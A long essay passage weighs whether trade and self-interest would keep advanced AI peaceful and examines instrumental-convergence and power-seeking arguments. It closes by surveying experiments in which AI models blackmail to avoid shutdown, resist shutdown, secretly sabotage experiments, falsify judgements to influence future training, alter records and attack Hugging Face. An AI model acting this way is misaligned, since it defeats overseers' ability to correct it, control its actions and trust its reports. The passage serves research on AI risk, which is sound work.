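The person's hour of work is worth at most 4 chips to the machine, because at a higher price the machine would do the repairs itself. But the person also uses land and energy to grow food and keep warm. Suppose the machine could make 5 chips with the land and energy that keep the person alive for that hour. If it can seize them with little effort, it gains 5 chips and loses 2 repairs worth 4 chips. Trade then does not protect the person, even though the person still has the same comparative advantage in repairs.

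The machine could also force the person to work. Ignoring the cost of using force, the machine gets 2 chips an hour from trade, 4 from making the person do repairs in return for bare upkeep, and 5 from taking the land and energy. If the land and energy would yield only 1 chip, the machine would have no reason to take them, but forced labour would still bring in twice as much as trade. Comparative advantage gives the machine a reason to want the repairs, but not to pay a fair price for them. That reason has to come from something else, such as the cost of guards or the poor work of people who hate their employer.

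Progress makes the person's position worse. If the machine becomes ten times faster at both jobs and uses no more energy per hour, it still gives up 2 chips to do a repair, so the person's hour is still worth 4 chips. The person's land and energy would now yield 50. If the machine becomes faster only at making chips, the hour is worth 40 chips and the land and energy 50. The ratio between them is the same as at the start, because the person still does 2 repairs an hour and the machine could still do 2.5 with the same land and energy. When the machine is short of land or energy, being relatively good at repairs doesn't help the person, who has to get more repairs than the machine would from the same land and energy.

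The example also includes only one person. If billions of people offered repairs and the machine needed only a limited number, competition would push the price down towards half a chip, the price at which a person gains nothing by trading.

### Why people might stay worth hiring

Salib and Goldstein know that trade can fail in this way, but still think that people may remain worth trading with long after AI surpasses them. Machines might at first buy things people own, such as land, if they can make better use of them. This would give machines a reason for peace only until they had bought what they wanted. After that, people would have to offer their labour.

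People may also stay better than machines at some jobs for longer than expected. Salib and Goldstein suggest that training data for some tasks may be hard to get, that robots may be worse than human hands at delicate work, and that machines trained on human writing might prefer to have people do certain things. They cite folding laundry as something people do far better than AI. Binder reports on robots that fold laundry, which suggests that such examples can date quickly. Salib and Goldstein expect machines to catch up eventually.

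For their main argument, they imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is better than people at everything, including looking after its own servers. But if it uses its computing power to steer repair robots, it finds fewer primes. It might therefore prefer to hire people to look after the servers and pay them with something it can easily provide, such as the formula for a vaccine. Since there are infinitely many primes, it will always have a better use for its chips.

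The AI would be short of chips or energy to run copies of itself, rather than short of time. People are useful to it if chips are scarce, because they do not need advanced chips to live. But if energy is scarce, people use up what the AI needs, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". So trade lasts only while the AI is short of something that people use little of, and has valuable uses for every extra unit of it.

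A machine with a limited goal might not meet that last requirement. A system whose only goal was to cure malaria would have idle chips once it had done so, and no need to hire anyone to free them up. It would also have little use for more land or energy, so the end of trade would be much less dangerous than with the prime-finder.

### Chips or energy

If chip production holds back the growth of a machine economy, the world will take longer to fill with machines, and people will stay useful to them for longer. Chips are already scarce. Cotra notes that AI companies are straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones. In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion*, one reader thinks it very plausible that chip production will limit growth in this way. The reply is that chips make up only a small part of the capital a machine economy needs, so it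 could invest far more in making them.

A shortage of chips is hard to rely on because people and machines will be trying to end it. Chips consist mostly of common materials, and with enough factories and power one can make more. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing can do all valuable work. In the model, as computing power expands, wages settle at the value of the computing needed to replace the worker, which is the same ceiling as the 4 chips in the example.

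Binder's figures show roughly how low that ceiling could be. He prices a server with its share of a data centre at about $425,000, and uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. On that estimate, one server could do the thinking of about 130 full-time workers, at a cost of some $3,300 each. If the server lasts five years, the cost is about $650 per worker per year, or around $700 with electricity. This is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. While chips are scarce, their owners can charge far more than this, so wages could stay high. Carlsmith's estimate also has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If a worker's thinking takes ten times as much computing power, the ceiling rises to about $7,000 a year.

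On the same figures, machines that badly needed land for energy would cover cropland with solar panels rather than keep it to feed human workers, because the panels would support more labour. A robot working around the clock would use about 1.4 kilowatts, including its computing. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, and solar panels on that much land would supply around 10 kilowatts on average, enough for seven robots. But if matching a human brain took a hundred times as much computing, the panels could not run even one robot, and feeding a person would be the better use of the land.

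Machines would probably put solar panels in deserts before using farmland, since deserts are sunnier and nobody would fight for most of them. Panels across the whole Sahara might generate twenty times as much electricity as the world uses now. If electricity consumption doubled every two years from today's level, it would exceed that output within nine years.

### Wages too low to live on

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) disputes the argument from comparative advantage. He doesn't deny that people will have a comparative advantage in something, and people could always find work if they would do it for free. But he says the principle shows only that trade is better for both sides than no trade, so wages could still be too low to buy enough food.

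He starts from a standard model in which output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L* and capital *K*:

*Y* = *ALᵃKᵇ*

In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is *aALᵃ⁻¹Kᵇ*. Because *a* is less than 1, more labour means lower wages if nothing else changes, and AI that can replace any worker effectively adds labour. If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 for land, whose supply is fixed, then multiplying the labour supply by 100 cuts the wage to 16% of its old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage recovers to 63%, and technology would have to improve by nearly 60% to restore the old wage.

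Barnett thinks that technology may well improve by more than that for many years, and that wages may rise, but he does not expect this to last. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so progress must eventually slow down. After that, more AI workers would keep pushing wages down. When only humans work, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labour becomes scarce again. AI workers would keep the labour supply up, so wages could fall as low as the cost of running them. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

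His argument conflicts less with Salib and Goldstein's than it seems to. They describe a time when chips are scarce, while he describes one when machines have built all the chips they can use and are competing with people for land and energy. His 20-year estimate is more doubtful, because it depends on AI workers multiplying much faster than factories and railways, and AI could speed up building those too.

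### Living off property

Low wages need not mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, point out that people also have income from investments, and argue that full automation will probably make most people much better off even as wages collapse. Somebody who owned a small share of a machine economy that doubled every year or two would soon be very rich without doing any work. (Many people own no investments, so this would depend on governments or charity for a large part of the world.)

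Income of this kind depends on property that machines will respect or cannot easily take. Workers have a little protection because killing them would end their work, but owning shares gives no such protection. If machines no longer need anything from shareholders, they gain nothing by paying dividends and will continue only if refusing would be worse for them.

Horses show what can happen to workers who own nothing. Binder notes that horses worked the fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them, and that the economist Wassily Leontief expected something similar for human workers. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1918 to about 3 million in 1960, though nobody waged war on them. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something, but their work was no longer worth the land that grew their oats, so their owners stopped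 breeding them or sold them for slaughter.

Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, they own the land and the factories, and they can fight to keep them. Learning new jobs helps only while people can do some jobs at a lower cost than machines. Ownership and the ability to fight are not about labour, but they could make it harder to take what people have. One proposal for making trade secure is to give people and machines legal rights to enforce contracts. Salib and Goldstein also mention a cruder one, a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources AI values if AI took over.

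Anyone who expects trade to bring lasting peace must assume that machines will stay short of chips for as long as the peace is meant to last, or that people's property will be too hard to seize even when their labour is worth less than their upkeep. Those who expect people to be displaced as horses were must assume that machines will overcome the chip shortage and become limited by land and energy, and that by then they will be able to take both from eight billion owners with little difficulty. Barnett's economics makes the first of these later assumptions plausible in the long run, but it doesn't address the second, because his model includes a market in which everyone pays for what they use.

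## Why many different goals may favour taking power

A machine that wants to make chips has an obvious use for land and energy. Most goals have nothing to do with either, but a machine could still want land and energy as instrumental goals, to help it do something else. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that almost any sufficiently capable machine would want certain things for this reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence because machines with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

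A system whose only goal is to cure malaria has reason to preserve itself and to acquire resources such as laboratories. It also has reason to preserve its goal, because it would stop working on malaria if its owners retrained it to write advertisements, and to improve itself, because it would do better research if it were more intelligent. The same would be true if its goal were to calculate the digits of π. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that most of these means are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

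Bostrom also held that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to make paperclips. He called this the orthogonality thesis. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he used these two ideas to outline an argument that creating a superintelligent machine would by default end in existential catastrophe, meaning roughly extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.

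### The steps from a goal to disempowerment

The full argument needs several premises, and each brings in an assumption of its own.

1. The machine has a long-term goal and acts effectively to achieve it. *This assumes that companies will build such machines, and that training won't also give them enough concern for people.*
2. Staying on, keeping its goal, becoming more capable and gaining resources would help it achieve the goal. *This assumes that the goal isn't an unusual one, such as being switched off.*
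3. The machine will try to get these things. *This assumes that they are worth the cost and risk, and that nothing else the machine values stands in the way.*
4. It will try to get so much that people could no longer decide their own future. *This assumes that a moderate amount would not satisfy it, and that its gain would be people's loss.*
5. It will succeed. *This assumes that people cannot stop it.*
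6. The machine therefore disempowers humans.

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers from the usefulness of these things that agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he says, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he cares more about the time it would take. Nate Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

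In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much power machines would seek. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Even bank robbers rarely want permanent control over humanity. Thorstad therefore asks for an argument that machines would seek power to a degree that would be catastrophic if they succeeded. He thinks the leading arguments establish something much weaker.

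### One outcome or three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small decision tree illustrates their theorem. A machine can let its owners shut it down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or it can stay on and choose one of three other permanent outcomes, A, B and C.

There are 24 ways of ranking the four outcomes from best to worst. Shutdown ranks first in 6 of them. In the other 18 (three-quarters), the machine does better by staying on. If staying on left 99 outcomes open instead of three, it would be better in 99% of rankings.

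The theorem doesn't require every ranking to be equally likely. Suppose a machine gets a reward of 10 from shutdown, 3 from A, 2 from B and 1 from C. It will let its owners shut it down. But if we shuffle the four rewards among the four outcomes in every possible way, shutdown gets the 10 in only a quarter of the shuffles. Whatever rewards we start with, staying on is best in at least as many shuffles as shutdown is. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say something is best for "most" reward functions.

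They define the power that a machine has in a state *s* as

*Power*(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward from the best plan that starts in *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the machine can no longer affect. A reward that comes one step later counts *γ* times as much, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. The average covers all the goals the machine might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A machine that can still choose between A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three.

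The result depends on how far ahead the machine looks. If *γ* is 0, the machine considers only the next step, and staying on is no more likely to be best than shutting down. The three-quarters figure applies to a machine that maximises its average reward over the long run, which is why the argument begins with a long-term goal.

Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to a moment in the video game Pac-Man when going left means running into a ghost. Dying leads to one final screen, while the other directions leave thousands of lasting patterns of play open. Under most reward functions, avoiding the ghost is therefore better, even though hardly any of those functions resemble the game's real scoring system.

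### The theorem's assumptions

The theorem concerns machines that always find the best possible plan, in a world with a finite number of states that they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues point out that real tasks are rarely like this and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They say that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Even under these assumptions, more power is not always better. In one example, a machine can take a short route to either of two lasting outcomes, or a longer route that also makes a third available. The longer route gives it more power (3/4, against 2/3 for the short route). But the longer route is best only if the machine prefers the third outcome to the other two, which is true for one in three of its possible goals.

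In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result from machines that plan perfectly to any way of making decisions that depends on the expected value of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on.

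The word "most" is more of a problem. As Elstner observes in a forum discussion, the theorems describe a whole population of possible agents, and don't prove that any one agent will probably seek power. Developers do not choose goals by shuffling rewards among outcomes. Thorstad compares the machine to himself, meeting an old lady at a crossing. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been a robber. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most shuffles would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to become a criminal.

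He also shows that the count depends on how we describe shutdown. We could replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a place the machine can never leave but where it can settle into any of many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has four such states, it contains the favourite outcome in four-sevenths of all rankings, so by the theorem most rankings now favour going to sleep. Thorstad accepts the objection that no sensible machine would care which sheep it was counting, but then we can learn little from the number of outcomes on each side until we know which differences the machine cares about.

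I find no good answer to this in the theorem, so the case for worry has to come from how training produces goals.

Training can fail to instil the intended goal, as it did with the boat that circled a lagoon instead of finishing its race. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a badly worded instruction need not lead to an extremely harmful plan. But an answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do over months of unsupervised work, and experiments on how systems behave are a better guide.

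### Random desires

Gallow concedes much to Bostrom before objecting. He imagines a superintelligent machine called Sia, assumes that its desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would probably do. He proves that in a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. But he finds that when Sia faces a series of choices, it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later.

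He illustrates the bias towards later choices with a game in which Sia can either take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and Sia is equally likely to prefer any of them, it has only a one in ten chance of taking the first. Much the same reasoning applies to the choice between shutdown and staying on.

Gallow denies that the bias towards having more choices amounts to a desire for survival or power. Suppose that Sia can either choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. This bias favours Russian roulette. Getting rid of people might also leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents keep forcing decisions on it. A plan to get rid of them would also leave a lot to chance, because people would respond unpredictably. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said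 that some of the biases favour plans for seeking power while others count against them, and that he had no idea which would be stronger.

He adds that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

Gallow's result about single choices is a weak objection, because resources are useful for later choices, and his result covers cases where there are none. He disagrees more deeply with Bostrom about what a machine might care about. Gallow allows Sia to have desires about its own acts as well as their results, so it might dislike interrupting its work on π to take over a power station. If such likes and dislikes are random, the power station's usefulness has little effect on what Sia is likely to choose. But a machine that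 companies have trained to get results would probably care mainly about results, so usefulness would matter more. Training could also give it a strong dislike of seizing power. That would be good news, but it would result from the training and not from the machine's self-interest.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override a machine as a disadvantage to the machine, whatever its goal. It tries to avoid the question of how goals are distributed by deriving the direction of the machine's incentive from premises about its persistence. But it accepts Gallow's point that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what the machine will do.

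### Machines without a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks the worry that machines will seek power confuses intelligence with the desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 essay, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that humans have both because of evolution. Our ancestors had to survive and compete with one another, so we inherited a fear of death and an interest in status. Machines did not evolve this way, so LeCun and Zador argue that they will not have these drives, however intelligent they are, unless somebody builds them in.

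This argument is right about instincts, but it doesn't answer Omohundro and Bostrom, whose reasoning doesn't require the machine to have any. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because then it couldn't fetch the coffee. Turner and colleagues wrote partly in response to this dispute, and in their model the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from the structure of the choices and requires no humanlike motive.

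LeCun has a better argument about design. In a 2019 online debate with Russell and others, he doubted that people clever enough to build superintelligent machines would foolishly give them crude objectives without safeguards. An engineer can design the robot to stop when asked, and can add restrictions if it misbehaves. How much this helps depends on whether training reliably instils the restrictions and whether people discover failures while they can still correct them.

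Gallow also questions whether an intelligent machine must want anything. Software already plays chess and manages finances without desires in any ordinary sense. Tarsney agrees that intelligence may not require goals, but expects companies to build systems that pursue them, because a system that can carry out a long plan on its own can replace a worker.

Researchers also disagree about whether machines would protect their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. One reply is that AI systems will probably preserve them anyway, because people tend to judge the future by their present values, current AI systems seem to do so a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. This seems enough to predict behaviour, which depends on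 how machines are built and not on what rationality requires. Gallow, though sceptical, considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires or adopt new ones that would make it choose a particular prize. Keeping them leaves two possible results and changing them leaves one, so if the three are equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it keeps its desires two times in three.

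### Bounded and open-ended goals

Almost any goal gives a machine a use for some resources. Whether it has a use for all of them depends largely on whether the goal is open-ended, so that more is always better, or bounded, so that the machine can fully or almost fully achieve it.

Suppose that a machine can accept the resources people allow it or try to take everything, and that a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. If *U* measures how well it achieves its goal, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

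*p* > *U*(what people allow it) / *U*(everything)

Say that the malaria system has a 99% chance of curing malaria with the laboratories it has, and would have a 99.9% chance with all the world's resources. It should try to take over only if it is more than 99.1% sure of succeeding. Now take the prime-finder, and suppose that it finds primes in proportion to its resources. If people allow it 1% of the world's resources, an attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1%. (The damage done by fighting would raise both thresholds.)

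So a bounded goal protects people well against a moderate-power machine, which runs a real risk of failure, but much less against a high-power one. If the malaria system were 99.99% sure of success, even its tiny gain would justify the attempt, unless it also cared about something that taking over would damage. Bostrom pointed out that a machine can never be certain it has achieved its goal, so it can always use more resources, if only to check.

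A time limit also gives a machine less reason to take power. Gallow gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the milk. But haste isn't always safe. In Russell's story of the cancer cure, the machine gives everyone tumours because it is trying to find a cure quickly.

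The theorem of Turner and colleagues is also less worrying if goals are bounded. Suppose that three of the four outcomes in the decision tree would satisfy a machine completely and the fourth would be worthless to it. If the worthless outcome is shutdown, the machine will resist it. In the other three cases, shutdown is as good as anything the machine could achieve by staying on, so it has no reason to resist. The theorem still holds, because shutdown is never strictly better than staying on, however the values are shuffled among the outcomes. But a machine that is indifferent to shutdown poses little threat.

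A real machine might have several goals at once, and even a minor one could matter a great deal if it is open-ended. If the malaria system also had a slight interest in prime numbers, that interest might determine what it did once malaria was nearly cured. Thorstad calls this danger "rapid swamping", in which a machine could achieve so much of some goal that the gain outweighs the harm of disempowering people. He sees no good evidence that training will produce misalignment that severe. But nobody has shown that it won't, and a goal such as increasing a company's profits has no natural stopping point.

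### When nearly all power is within reach

Tarsney's theorems show most clearly when the argument is strong. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about for different outcomes. Survival counts as power in this sense because a dead agent can't affect anything, and a living one could usually get the same result by doing nothing. If one option widens the range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it and accept at least a small risk to get it.

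Most real options widen the range of what a machine can bring about in some ways and narrow it in others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets a machine rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one to a half and leaves each of the others with a chance of one-sixth. A machine that objects to only one outcome prefers the first option, because the second would leave a one-sixth chance of that outcome. A machine that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a half chance of that outcome instead of a third. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict what a machine with unknown goals will choose.

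The difficulty mostly disappears if the machine can get near-absolute power, because it can then bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or had to give up a great deal to get it. He thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power.

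A machine can also gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so willing to defer that any one of them could have chosen the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. But when agents want different things and won't give way, they compete for power, at least in part. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when machines that seek power would disempower others.

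### A tendency, a probability or a near certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost literally. Gallow quotes an earlier statement by Yudkowsky that if somebody builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present circumstances, the death of everyone on Earth is "the obvious thing that would happen". Instrumental convergence is only part of their case. They also argue that developers train AI systems without controlling what goals the systems end up with, and that a superhuman machine would win any conflict.

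Someone who accepts both claims has good reason to be very worried, because a machine with strange goals could then take nearly all power. But near certainty requires high confidence in every step. If each of the five assumptions in the numbered argument had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. For the conclusion to be 95% certain, each would need a chance of about 99%. These figures are for a single machine, and if companies build many, only one has to go wrong.

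The argument does show that a machine with an open-ended, long-term goal, little concern for anything a takeover would harm, and a good chance of gaining near-total power would have a strong reason to take that power. But no theorem establishes how probable such a machine is. The three-quarters in the decision tree is a share of possible rankings, not a forecast. To make a forecast, we would need to know which goals training produces and how often they are open-ended.

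Gallow and Thorstad are right that nobody has shown that catastrophe follows from an agent's rationality alone. But their criticisms give less support to the hope that self-interest will keep the peace, because the machines they describe as harmless mostly want limited things or care about people. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent machine would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

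## What present AI systems show

Researchers can partly determine by experiment which goals training produces. Since 2025, they have been giving AI systems chances to act against people's wishes and counting how often the systems do so. Nearly all these systems are language models, programs that produce text. The researchers run them as agents, meaning that they can also send emails, edit files and work through a long task without help. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is useful evidence of why a model did something, but it isn't conclusive, because the written reasoning may not be what led to the decision.

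### Blackmail, and how it went away

In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a test in which Claude Opus 4 read fictional company emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic then put 16 models from several companies through similar scenarios in "Agentic Misalignment" (June 2025), running the main blackmail test 100 times on each. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, according to the central finding quoted by software developer Simon Willison. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) gives blackmail rates of 79% to 96%, but these are the rates for the worst models.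 Models often disobeyed direct orders not to cause harm. They also blackmailed more often when their reasoning treated the situation as real rather than as a test. Anthropic noted that it had deliberately left the models few other options and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has blackmailed anyone in the original test. The company now thinks the behaviour came mostly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Later training consisted mainly of ordinary chat and did too little to discourage misconduct by models working as agents. Training on examples in which a model resisted similar temptations cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller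 set of examples, in which a model advises a person facing a dilemma, worked just as well.

Training can remove a particular kind of misconduct, and it seems to work better when it teaches the reasons for behaving well. It is less certain how far the improvement extends. After training on scenarios like the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic also acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

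*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on models from several companies. The models refused to leak the files in the espionage scenario, and in the blackmail scenario they either refused or ran out of space while refusing. But the scenarios had been public for a year, and the study warns that a real test would need harder, less familiar ones.

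### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, tested whether models would let people switch them off. In more than 100,000 trials, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through the list, they told the model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway.

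*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts tests in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had orders both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and could reasonably have concluded that the problems came first. When the researchers told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models were told that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.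 This is hard to reconcile with a desire to survive, which should have made the models resist more when they learned that they were about to be deleted.

Thorstad doubts that the experiment tells us much about catastrophes. The models were not doing anything harmful, the experiment used only one kind of task, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to extrapolate far. But the models that resisted did so because they had a task to finish, like Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot. A model that fails to follow the most emphatic instruction one time in fifty might be acceptable as a maths tutor but not as the operator of a power station.

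### Disobedience on principle

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one of their fictional scenarios, an AI runs experiments for a research team that plans to alter another model. The AI has objected that the change would leave the other model unable to withdraw its consent, and the project leader has overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models.

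Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made one secret change. The other ten models made no secret changes in 200 runs, but they often blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs.

In another experiment, a model had to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed its operator's instructions. Sonnet had always refused, for example because the work would have helped maintain a system for watching citizens, so the correct answer was always no. The researchers collected 90 judgements from each model under each of several conditions. In the standard condition, they told the model that the company would train future models not to behave like any model judged disobedient. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong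 answer 85.6% of the time. When they told it that the company would instead train future models not to behave like those judged obedient, the figure fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

Only the stated use of the answer had changed, so this is good evidence that the models were trying to influence future training. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning described the models at stake as future versions of itself. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to confirming that machines will try to protect their goals. The models were protecting decent values, such as opposition to mass surveillance. But if a model will falsify a record to protect its values, people can't rely on its records to find out whether those values are good.

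A stricter definition of obedience cut Mythos Preview's wrong answers to 6.7%, mostly because the model now usually declined to answer. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong answers even under the looser definition, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

Lynch and colleagues warn that they were searching for interesting failures and adjusted their scenarios to suit particular models. Twenty runs are enough to show that a model's behaviour recurs, but not to rank the models. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so this does not seem to have made much difference, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

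Some models did harm by obeying. In a scenario about a company founder who wanted to hide a payment to himself, DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13. In one run, GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

### Playing at nuclear war

Blackmail and sabotage are weak evidence of how a machine would choose between war and a settlement. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied that choice by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then, without seeing the other's choice, chose an action that could differ from their announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

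Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was returning to its starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. When one side made a nuclear-level move, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

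All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident built into the game escalated a move that was already extreme.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons, and it lost all four of those it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. Payne infers that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. This seems right, though the games with deadlines also had different plots, so the deadline may not have been the only cause of the change in behaviour.

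The game's rules rewarded escalation, so its results do not show that language models would rather fight than settle. The side that escalated more took territory from the other in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a big enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore meant losing ground, and no ending counted as a success for both sides. The models also played the roles of human leaders, one of whom the instructions described as unpredictable and willing to take risks. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing.

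Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. But his results fit earlier research. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company. OpenAI had been testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit software flaws. The agents ran on several models, including an unreleased one that OpenAI called highly persistent. Some tasks were impossible because the flaws could not be exploited. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some, usually those with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate.

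*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of METR, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined in an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the main motive was to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

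The agents already had a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They didn't use it because they expected the scoring system to check how they had got the answers and disqualify them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. This is a reason to doubt that the fear of getting caught will keep machines in line, since here it led the agents from cheating in a test to attacking a company.

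Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. They divided up the work, and one agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some risked their own success by running experiments to benefit the group, though some of these agents already expected to be disqualified. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also describes an agent that refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious.

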